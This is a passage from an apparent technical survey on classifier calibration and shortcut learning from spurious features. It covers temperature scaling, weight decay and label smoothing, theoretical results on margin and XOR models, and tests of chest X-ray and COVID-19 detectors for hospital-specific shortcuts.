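The search for T is easy because the loss, plotted against 1/T, has a single valley, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. They also show that if the model makes no errors on the calibration set, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the procedure pushes every confidence towards 100%. This is the problem of the growing weight again, with 1/T as the weight. The most likely reason for having no errors is that the calibration set is too small. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, though that also rules out correcting a model that is truly underconfident.

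The same correction works for a service that returns only probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro note that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one is equivalent to dividing the logits by T. For probabilities of 98.2% and 1.8% with T = 2, the square roots are 0.991 and 0.134, and rescaling gives 88.1% again.

The fitted temperature T also shows whether the model is overconfident overall (T clearly above 1) or underconfident (T below 1). Mattei and Loureiro trace this idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 tested the calibration of two-class predictions by checking whether 1/T differed from 1.

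Guo and colleagues tried temperature scaling on a range of networks. The table shows some of their results, measured by expected calibration error (ECE).

| Network and data | Error rate before and after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.0% | 15.0% | 2.3% |
| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| 152-layer ResNet, ImageNet | 22.3% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
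| Small text classifier, Reuters news articles | 3.0% | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The news classifier was already well calibrated, so there was little to correct. More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant. For 100 classes, this means fitting 10,100 numbers, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 images to fit them. Matrix scaling raised the Wide ResNet's ECE to 24.4% and its error rate to 37.4%. Mattei and Loureiro cite later work in which matrix scaling with careful regularisation was competitive.

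### What a temperature cannot correct

Temperature scaling never changes the model's answer, and Mattei and Loureiro proved that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits that always preserves the predicted class. If the photograph with logits of 4 and 0 shows a cow, the model still answers "camel" after scaling, with 88% confidence. At a threshold of 95%, this wrong answer no longer counts as a confident error.

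With two classes, the correction also keeps the same ranking of answers by confidence. A clinic that sends the least confident tenth of its scans to a radiologist would send the same scans before and after the correction. If it instead referred every scan below a fixed threshold, such as 95% confidence, it would send more scans after the correction lowered the confidence scores.

Temperature scaling uses the same temperature for all inputs, so overconfidence on some can cancel underconfidence on others. In the first section's example, a classifier gave 1,000 answers at 95% confidence and got all 50 cows on sand wrong and everything else right. The best temperature is 1, which changes nothing, so the classifier remains 95% confident in its wrong answer for every cow on sand.

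Clarté and colleagues measured how much the true probability varies among inputs that logistic regression gives the same confidence. They used ten training examples per weight and artificial data, which let them compute the true probability for each input. The probabilities varied widely, so they call calibration "only a very partial fix". For instance, answers at 75% confidence are calibrated on average if half of them have a true probability of 95% and the other half 55%.

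Only part of that variation comes from the classifier. Clarté and colleagues compared it with the best possible method, which averages predictions over all possible weights according to their probability given the training data. This method was perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities also differed from the true ones for individual inputs. Its error rate was 17.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression and 14.8% for a classifier that knew the true weights. The training set was too small to determine those weights, and no adjustment of the outputs can make up for that.

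When there are many classes, temperature scaling can correct the top probability but leave others wrong. For example, a photograph may be equally likely to show either of two similar species, while a network with 100 classes gives a logit of 10 to one of them and 0 to the other 99 classes. A temperature of about 2.2 lowers the first species' probability to the correct 50%. But it spreads the remaining 50% evenly over the other classes, so the second species gets only 0.5%. The ECE uses only the top answer's probability, so it would not detect this error.

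Chidambaram and Ge proved more generally that if classes overlap and a network is near-certain around its training points, even the best possible temperature can leave the full set of probabilities little better than uniform guessing when there are many classes. They also proved that a variant of Mixup, a method that trains on blends of examples with correspondingly blended labels, avoids the problem for some distributions with overlapping classes. Ordinary Mixup beat temperature scaling in their tests on photographs, but they created the overlap by adding wrong labels, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to correctly labelled data.

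### Limiting confidence during training

Weight decay keeps the weights from growing by adding a penalty to the loss equal to (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights. In the two-animal example, the loss is then lowest at a finite weight. With λ = 0.01, the best weight is about 3.4, which gives a confidence of 73% at x = 0.3. With λ = 0.1, the best weight is about 1.6, and the confidence is 62%.

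The weight decay strength that is best for accuracy needn't be best for calibration. When Guo and colleagues increased the weight decay on a 110-layer network, its calibration kept improving well past the point of highest accuracy. Too much weight decay can make a model underconfident, as Clarté and colleagues found. They also compared choosing the strength, λ, by the lowest error rate on held-out data with choosing it by the lowest loss. The two methods gave nearly the same error rates, but choosing by the loss usually left less overconfidence on average. The exceptions came with larger training sets and noisier labels. Choosing by the loss also moved the probabilities for individual inputs further from the best available estimates.

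Label smoothing instead changes the target probabilities, for example from 1 to 0.95 for the labelled class and from 0 to 0.05 for the other class. The loss is then lowest when the model gives those probabilities. In the two-animal example, the weight stops growing at ln 19, or about 2.9, and the confidence at 0.3 is 71%. Bai and colleagues note that John Platt used a form of label smoothing against overconfidence in logistic regression in 1999. The weakness of label smoothing is that the developer chooses the 5%. If the shape of the back is enough to identify the animal, a model that stops at 95% is underconfident.

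Training can also stop early, before the weights get large. Wu and colleagues simulated logistic regression with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features. At a well-chosen stopping point, the expected loss and the error rate were both close to the best achievable, but they got worse as training went on to fit every example. They also proved that when outcomes are noisy and features outnumber examples, stopping at the right time makes the calibration error shrink towards zero as the data grow, while training to the end does not. Early stopping acts much like weight decay. For matching settings, the weights the two methods produce differ in direction by at most 45 degrees.

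The right time to stop training in that proof depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice. Developers can instead watch the loss on held-out data and stop when it starts to rise. Stopping then may make a deep network less accurate, since Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network gained two points of accuracy after its test loss had begun to rise. In that case it is probably better to keep training for accuracy and then lower the network's confidence with temperature scaling.

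## How training on correct labels produces reliance on spurious features

Changing the temperature cannot correct a classifier that calls every cow on sand a camel, because the classifier uses the wrong property of the picture. The animal's shape is a core feature, which means it determines the label wherever people use the model. The ground is a spurious feature, which researchers often call a shortcut. It goes with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Cows on grass and camels on sand form the majority groups, in which the spurious feature matches the label, while cows on sand and camels on grass form the minority groups.

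### Core features that predict the label only partly

Suppose distance blurs the animals, so that the visible shape points to the right animal in 80% of the training pictures. The ground matches the animal in 90% of them, whichever way the shape points. The best possible model for these pictures uses both clues:

| Clues that point to the true animal | Share of training pictures | Best probability for the true animal |
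|---|---|---|
| Shape and ground | 72% | 97% |
| Ground only | 18% | 69% |
| Shape only | 8% | 31% |
| Neither | 2% | 3% |

Using the ground as well as the shape raises accuracy from 80% to 90% and halves the lowest possible cross-entropy, from 0.50 to 0.25. More pictures from the same source would only confirm this rule. But when shown cows on a beach, the model always answers "camel", with 69% confidence if the shape suggests a cow and 97% if it doesn't.

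Tuning the model on held-out data from the same source as the training data doesn't help much either. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves that, in linear regression with a penalty on large weights, the penalty with the lowest test loss on such data lies in a range where a stronger penalty makes the model rely more on the spurious feature.

### A bias towards simple features

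Networks can also prefer a spurious feature that predicts the label only as well as the core feature, or less well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour works except for polar bears, while shape works almost always but needs a more complicated boundary between the classes. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if one class has positive values and the other negative, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along a line.

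Shah and colleagues built artificial examples of 50 numbers each, in which one number was a simple feature and the other 49 were features with five bands. Any one of the 50 was enough to determine the label. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled feature values among the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling all the others at once left its logits essentially unchanged. When the simple feature was missing, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they could learn the five-band features.

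The same happened with images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. In another test, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of the labels, while the complex ones predicted all of them. Small networks relied on the simple feature anyway and got about 5% of test examples like those in training wrong.

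The complex features have almost no effect on such a network's logits, so it stays highly confident when they contradict the simple one. But these datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features in real data tend to be simple. That is plausible for grass and sand, which a model can tell apart by average colour.

### A simple core feature that predicts every label

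Nagarajan and colleagues looked for cases that neither explanation covers. Their simplest example reduces each picture to two numbers. Shape is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and ground is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The model computes

score = w · shape + v · ground

and answers "cow" if the score is positive. An example's margin is its score if it shows a cow and minus its score if it shows a camel, so a positive margin means a right answer.

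Long training moves the weights towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes, as the previous section explained. That direction belongs to the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Majority examples have a margin of w + v and minority examples a margin of w − v. The smallest weights that make both margins at least 1 are w = 1 and v = 0, since any positive v would require w to be at least 1 + v. The widest-margin rule therefore gives the ground no weight, even if the training set has only one cow on sand.

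Yet classifiers trained on real images do use the background. Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to two properties of the data, geometric skew and statistical skew.

Geometric skew arises because some examples are harder than others to classify by their core features. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted rules that used only the core features of handwritten digits and required a margin of at least 1 on every training example. Larger training sets required larger weights, probably because they contain more rare and difficult cases. A minority group is small, so much smaller weights are enough to classify it. A rule can therefore use the spurious feature for the majority and rely on core features only as much as it needs to classify the minority correctly.

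For example, suppose the shape value is 0.2 for the least distinct cow on grass but 1 for every cow on sand. A rule based on shape alone needs a weight of w = 5. If the rule also gives the ground a weight v, the conditions are 0.2w + v ≥ 1 and w − v ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that meet them are w = 5/3 and v = 2/3. The length of this weight vector is about 1.8 instead of 5, so this is the widest-margin rule. It classifies every training picture correctly. But a new cow on sand with a shape value of 0.2 scores 0.2 × 5/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the model classifies it as a camel.

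Nagarajan and colleagues also proved bounds on the weight of the spurious feature. Let r be the size of the core-only weights needed for the minority divided by the size needed for all the examples. Then

1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1

As the minority shrinks, r approaches zero and the lower bound on v approaches 1. Changing the ground then lowers an example's margin by about 2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into −1. When r is close to 1, the upper bound keeps v close to zero.

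Nagarajan and colleagues strengthened the link between digit and background in the training data and reversed it in the test data. The widest-margin classifier's accuracy fell as the link grew stronger. A ResNet trained on photographs with a coloured line that usually matched the class lost at least 10 points of accuracy. Another ResNet learned to tell cats from dogs using mostly bluish pictures and a few greenish ones. It lost at least 20 points when all the test pictures were greenish, although the tint was unrelated to the label. The researchers attribute this loss to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels.

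Statistical skew can cause reliance on the ground even in the example with two numbers, because real training stops after a finite time. Both weights start at zero, where every example has the same influence. If 95% of the examples belong to the majority, the first step raises the shape weight by one unit and the ground weight by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 units. The minority examples soon have much higher losses than the majority, which stops the ground weight from growing. Reliance on the ground then fades only as the shape weight grows relative to the ground weight, and this growth slows because the steps shrink as the loss falls.

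With the exponential loss, e to the power of minus the margin, the weights have an exact formula. If p is the majority's share and training takes very small steps for a total time t, then

w + v = ln(1 + 2pt)

w − v = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

For p = 95% this gives:

| Training time | Shape weight | Ground weight | Ground weight ÷ shape weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 0.24 |
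| 1,000,000 | 13.0 | 1.5 | 0.11 |

Training a thousand times longer only halves the relative influence of the ground. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the influence of a spurious feature declines at the same rate, in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, for a wider class of tasks without geometric skew. The decline is slower when the spurious feature matches the label more often.

To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, researchers made two copies of every training image, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that disagreed. For a second training set, they duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change which boundary has the widest margin, so any extra reliance on the spurious feature had to come from statistical skew. Networks trained on the second set were more vulnerable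 to changes in the spurious feature, with both digits and photographs.

### Memorised exceptions

A model that relies on a spurious feature can still reach 100% training accuracy by memorising the examples where that feature doesn't match the label. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number gave the label exactly. Another was ten times as large and matched the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the larger number matched the label, but only about 30% of the time when it didn't.

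The model could use the noise to fit the training minority. Each minority example has its own random noise pattern, and the model can set its noise weights to the sum of these patterns, each multiplied by the sign of its label. If each pattern contains d numbers, this raises the margin of each memorised example by an amount proportional to d. The effect on other examples grows only as √d, so when d is large enough, the model can fit the minority examples without disrupting its predictions for the majority. A new minority example has a different noise pattern, so the model falls back on the spurious feature.

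Puli and colleagues proved that the widest-margin rule relies more on the spurious feature than on the perfect core feature when the minority is small, the spurious feature is large enough and there are enough noise features. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than there are examples. Small models can also memorise, although a large model may make it easier.

### How the wrong answers become confident

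Suppose the training set has no cows on sand or camels on grass. The training loss depends only on the combined contribution of the ground and the animal's shape to the score. Gradient descent gives more weight to the ground if the ground varies more strongly in the input. For instance, if the ground is recorded as ±1.6 and the shape as ±1, the ground's weight grows 1.6 times as fast and multiplies a number 1.6 times as large, so the ground contributes about 2.5 times as much to the score.

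With both features put back on the ±1 scale, such a model might have a weight of 2 on shape and 5 on background. A cow on grass scores 2 + 5 = 7 and gets the right answer with 99.9% confidence. A cow on sand scores 2 − 5 = −3, so the probability of "camel" is

1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 95%

The shape clearly shows a cow, but it lowers the confidence in "camel" only from 99.3% to 95%. If further training doubles both weights, the confidence in "camel" rises to 99.8%.

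### A theorem about a rule hidden behind a shortcut

Linear models don't show what happens when a network has to learn the core feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies this case using inputs of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule: it is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples. The minority examples, where it differs from the label, make up the remaining fraction λ. The other numbers are random, and there is no label noise.

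The model is a two-layer network whose hidden neurons each take a weighted sum of the inputs and replace negative results with zero. Training adjusts both layers together by stochastic gradient descent, using a fresh batch of examples at each step and the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. The theorem holds for a large enough constant C under these conditions:

| Quantity | Condition |
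|---|---|
| Minority share λ | much smaller than 1/log d |
| Learning rate η | well above log(d)/d^C and well below 1/(log d)³ |
| Number of hidden neurons | well above (log d)⁵ and well below d^C |
| Size of the starting weights θ | well above d^(−C/2) and well below 1/(log d)^(5C) |
| Batch size | much larger than d · (log d)⁶/θ² |

After roughly log(d)/η steps, or slightly fewer for larger starting weights, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − d^(−C):

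majority accuracy ≥ 1 − d^(−C)

minority accuracy ≤ d^(−C)

As d grows, accuracy approaches one on the majority group and zero on the minority group. Without the spurious feature, the network would learn XOR with about this much training.

The proof divides training into three phases. In the first, which is very short, the weight on the spurious feature takes the same sign as the output weight in every neuron. In the second, the spurious weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but the spurious weights begin this phase about √d times larger. By the end of the phase, the network's answer is the third number for almost every input.

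The third phase takes up most of the training. The majority examples now have large margins and small losses, so the spurious weights grow more slowly. They don't shrink, because there are too few minority examples to reduce them. The large spurious weights also suppress the growth of the XOR weights exponentially. Margins in the two groups are about equal in size and opposite in sign, so the network is about as confident in its wrong answers for the minority as in its right answers for the majority.

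The assumption that minority examples become vanishingly rare matters only in the third phase. If λ stays constant, the minority's losses eventually stop the spurious weights from growing and can make them shrink, allowing the XOR weights to grow. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated this with d = 100. In the run they show with a 10% minority share, the XOR weights were still suppressed at the end. At large enough shares, several neurons learned the true rule, XOR, around step 500 while others kept the spurious feature, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly.

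This evidence is preliminary, since the proof doesn't cover a constant λ. A simplified calculation for one neuron does suggest how much the minority's share matters. Once the spurious weight has levelled off, the XOR weight grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)

per unit of training time. The rate is 0.44 for a minority share of 20% and 0.025 for a share of 0.2%, about 18 times slower. Even when a network could learn the true rule, training may well stop before it does.

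### Why strongly correlated features come first

The kernel account explains the order in terms of how training on one example affects others. The neural tangent kernel records, for each pair of examples, how much a small training step on one changes the network's output for the other. Patterns shared by many examples get a push from each of them. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) break the kernel into independent patterns, its eigenfunctions, each with a number λ (its eigenvalue, unrelated to the minority share above). With squared-error loss and an extremely wide network, the error along a pattern shrinks as

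e^(−ηλt)

so patterns with larger eigenvalues disappear from the error sooner.

Lim and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for a linear network trained on round clusters of data. Suppose two majority clusters each hold 45% of the examples and two minority clusters each hold 5%. The four centres lie at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions, and the examples scatter around each centre with a variance of 0.1. The eigenvalue for a cluster's direction is the variance plus the cluster's share of the examples, which is 0.55 for a majority cluster and 0.15 for a minority one. At ηt = 5, 6% of the error remains along the majority directions and 47% along the minority ones.

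Longer training doesn't remove the imbalance. The final weight on a cluster's direction is the cluster's share divided by the direction's eigenvalue, which is 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 for a majority cluster and 0.05/0.15 = 0.33 for a minority one. Both weights would be 1 if there were no scatter within clusters, so the scatter keeps the majority's direction dominant after training.

Lim and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning has causes other than the preference for wide margins, because they obtained their result with squared error, which penalises margins above 1 as well as below. Puli and colleagues had proved that a linear rule with the same margin on every training example uses only the core feature. The two results are compatible because equal margins are possible in Puli and colleagues' data, where one number equals the label exactly. When data form scattered clusters, generally no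 linear rule can achieve equal margins.

The theory covers linear networks, but Lim and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 on two common image datasets. In one, nearly all the waterbirds appear in front of water and nearly all the landbirds in front of land. In the other, most of the blond people are women. The researchers identified by hand the labels that the network's mistakes followed, and found that these shortcut labels matched the kernel's leading patterns better than the true labels did.

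Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, also conclude that networks first learn the features that explain more of the variation in the data. In their experiment with coloured digits, the network learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the reliance on colour, while smaller batches weakened it. Their theory predicts that training on the whole dataset at once favours the shortcut and that small random batches favour the core feature. It assumes that the network already has separate parts for the two features. The neurons in the XOR simulations did separate in this way, but the theorem about that separation requires large batches, so it doesn't test the prediction about batch size.

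### Where in a network shortcuts form

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts form in a single layer, where a developer could look for them. They divided four kinds of image network into six blocks of layers and trained pairs of networks, one on data with a spurious feature and one on data without it. The two networks in each pair shared some blocks, so the difference in error rates measured what the other blocks contributed. Overall, the spurious feature raised error rates substantially. A ResNet-18 misclassified 2.1% of birds after training with uninformative backgrounds, and 18.2% after training with backgrounds that almost always matched the bird.

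The early and middle blocks did most of the encoding of the spurious feature, though no single block did all of it, and their share depended on the feature. In DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of a watermark. For the link between hair colour and gender, the fifth block alone accounted for 59%.

Most of the loss of core features came from later blocks. When the spurious feature was nearly always present, the final layer accounted for 67% to 88% of that loss. Most of the extra error disappeared if the final layer learned from clean data, even when the earlier blocks learned from skewed data. The earlier blocks must therefore still have held much of the information about the core feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov started these networks from ones already trained on ImageNet, which probably helped to preserve that information.

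Shortcuts spread across layers in other kinds of data too. *SpurAudio* (2026) reports that spurious background sounds lowered the accuracy of audio classifiers at the first layer, and that the drop grew with depth in a ResNet. In medical images, the layers involved depend on whether the shortcut covers the whole image or a small area, as Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) found in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*.

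Language models can pick up a shortcut from very few examples. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They put one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones, leaving the labels correct. With the names in only 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points on reviews whose sentiment disagreed with the name. At 1%, the model misclassified all such reviews. Group size can't explain this result, as it does in the kernel account, because so few reviews contained a name. But whenever a name appeared in training, it predicted the label perfectly.

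To trace the effect, Eshuijs and colleagues replaced the internal signals produced by one name with those produced by another. The model's first layer retrieved information about the name. A few attention heads (components that move information between words) near the end of the model then used that information to favour one label, regardless of what the rest of the review said about the film. Transferring only the signals along this path reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews that contained the "negative" actor.

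## Testing a model for spurious features

Eshuijs and colleagues could trace the shortcut in their film-review classifier because they had planted the actors' names themselves. Someone who has only a trained model doesn't know which spurious features it uses, if any. In most tests, researchers collect or create inputs on which a suspected feature no longer correlates with the label, then check whether the model's answers follow the feature. They usually report accuracy on these inputs rather than confidence, so many of their results don't show how confident the model was when it was wrong.

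### Accuracy by group

The easiest test uses held-out data the developer already has. The developer sorts the examples by both label and suspected feature, then compares accuracy on the majority and minority groups.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues did this with two image datasets that researchers still use. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of water or land, usually matching the bird's habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. For CelebA, the network had to classify photographs of celebrities as blond or dark-haired, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on held-out pictures, both on average and on the group, out of four, where it did worst.

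| Dataset and training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard training | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds, strong weight decay | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| CelebA, standard training | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong weight decay | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| CelebA, stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% |

With standard training, the network got at least 99.9% of the training pictures right in every group, presumably because it had memorised the exceptions. The weakness appeared only on held-out pictures, so measuring accuracy on the training data can't replace this test.

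The other rows show results for weight decay and early stopping, which some developers use to reduce overconfidence. Both kept the network from fitting every training picture and lowered its accuracy on the worst group. The weight decay here was at least a thousand times the usual strength, so ordinary amounts may do less harm. On CelebA, weight decay raised the average accuracy, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the model that did worse on the minority.

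A developer can compare only groups that someone has thought to record, and minority groups are often small. If a group has 50 test pictures and the model gets 30 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. Low accuracy may also have another cause, such as harder pictures. To check for this, a developer can train a second network on data in which the background does not predict the label, as Tsoy and Konstantinov did. Their network made few mistakes, so the birds themselves were not hard to tell apart.

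Sagawa and colleagues measured only accuracy, and they used the existing labels for the bird and celebrity photographs. A developer can look for confident errors by counting, in each group, the wrong answers with confidence above the chosen threshold.

### Data from another source

Sorting by group doesn't help if nobody has noticed the spurious feature. But running the model on data from another hospital, camera or country can reveal a problem before anyone knows what it is, because a spurious feature that predicts the label in one dataset often doesn't in another.

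Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They tested the networks on new X-rays from both institutions and on X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

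A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It probably achieved much of the higher score by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, so about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, and eight in ten of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

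Information about which hospital a case came from can't help the network when all the cases come from one institution. Tested on each institution separately, the network had an AUC of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. Its AUC in Indiana was similar, at 0.815, so it was about as good at finding pneumonia there as at Mount Sinai and NIH. The 0.931 is misleading because it includes the benefit of distinguishing between hospitals.

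Zech and colleagues also trained networks to recognise where an X-ray came from. One correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Another classified portable X-rays from Mount Sinai by whether they came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and was right about all 6,254 in the test set. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a model trained and used only at this hospital could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers looked through the images and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

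Although a network can recognise the hospital, a pneumonia detector doesn't necessarily use that information. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
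|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the two institutions' own patients, but its performance in Indiana never improved. It is less certain whether performance there got worse, because the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, which leaves each Indiana figure uncertain by about 0.1 either way.

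AUC depends only on how a model ranks its inputs, so it doesn't measure confidence. Zech and colleagues also published calibration plots, in which a slope of 1 means the actual pneumonia rate rises as fast as the predicted probability. For a network trained at Mount Sinai and tested on NIH patients, the slope was 0.047. Such a network can be badly overconfident about pneumonia without using any spurious feature, just because it learned from a hospital where a third of the X-rays had that label.

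Most of the labels were also doubtful, because programs had extracted them from radiologists' written reports, a method that often produces errors. Mount Sinai's program counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility, so inconsistent labelling may explain part of the difference between hospitals.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined a more extreme case. Many developers of COVID-19 detectors had taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks the same way, with 408 images from publications and websites as the infected cases and 112,120 NIH X-rays as the uninfected cases. The networks did well on held-out X-rays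 from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the first dataset, even though all the Spanish patients came from the same region.

The researchers checked whether the labels could explain the drop, since the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and an infected patient can have a normal-looking X-ray. The drop remained when they counted only patients in whose X-rays a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

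Good results at a new hospital can also be misleading. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or back to front, in both datasets. If men are more often infected at both hospitals, a network that uses sex as a clue will keep some of its performance at the second. They concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. Their comparison between hospitals, like most of this work, measured how well the networks ranked patients, not how confident they were.

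A high score on data from a model's own collection is a poor guide to which model will do better elsewhere. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, trained one network on COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, and another on data from Henry Ford Health, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals and months. The COVIDx network had an AUC of 1.00 on held-out X-rays from its own collection and 0.57 to 0.61 on three others. The Henry Ford network had an AUC of 0.78 on Henry Ford X-rays and 0.75 to 0.79 on X-rays from elsewhere. The Henry Ford labels came from PCR tests taken within a week of the X-ray, so they recorded infection rather than what the X-ray showed.

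Zhang and colleagues then looked for the shortcut in the data by training networks on only normal X-rays to recognise artificial changes in sharpness or contrast. These networks had no training on COVID-19, yet they separated infected from uninfected patients in COVIDx with AUCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On the three other collections, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. A developer can run this check before training the model itself, but it covers only the properties that someone suspects.

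### Edited inputs

A developer can also edit an input, trying to change only one feature, and directly measure how the model's probability changes. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the small markers that show a patient's left or right side between X-rays of infected and uninfected patients. Markers of the kind common in the infected group raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and markers of the kind common in the uninfected group lowered them. Because any clumsy edit might disturb a network, they also swapped random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect. The test works even if the disease label is wrong, since a marker cannot change whether the patient is infected.

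In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator of the same name, which adds a disease to a real chest X-ray based on a short text such as "right upper lobe mass". They added one of six diseases to X-rays with no reported disease, then compared the predictions of four existing models before and after. In all four, adding one disease changed the predictions for the others. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points.

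The four models were calibrated differently, so Cooke and colleagues replaced each probability with its percentile rank among the model's predictions for the whole dataset. A rise of 50 percentile points could therefore mean that the probability rose from 1% to 3% or from 10% to 90%, and only the second would be likely to produce a confident error.

Whether a changed prediction is wrong depends on what the edit actually added. Two radiologists reviewed 800 edited X-rays without knowing which disease the researchers had requested. They judged 93% realistic and, for the six diseases in the main study, found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of the images. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those meant to show each of the other diseases. A higher prediction for an enlarged heart may therefore be correct. The same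 explanation is less convincing for hernia predictions, which also changed when fluid was added to the lungs.

Edits might also leave traces that radiologists cannot see. Zhang and colleagues found that their contrast network could almost perfectly separate real X-rays from artificial ones made by RoentGen, the generator on which RoentMod is built. The problem may be smaller for RoentMod, because it starts from a real X-ray and Cooke and colleagues found no major change in the overall distribution of brightness. The original X-rays' labels came from written reports and may have missed disease in some patients. Such errors matter less here than they would for an accuracy figure, because each comparison uses two versions of the same X-ray.

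Training on edited images can teach a model the opposite shortcut. When Cooke and colleagues added such images to a new model's training data, adding one disease to an image no longer raised most of the model's predictions for other diseases, but the model tended to underpredict a disease when another was present. They attribute this to having requested only one disease in each edited image.

### Removing the evidence

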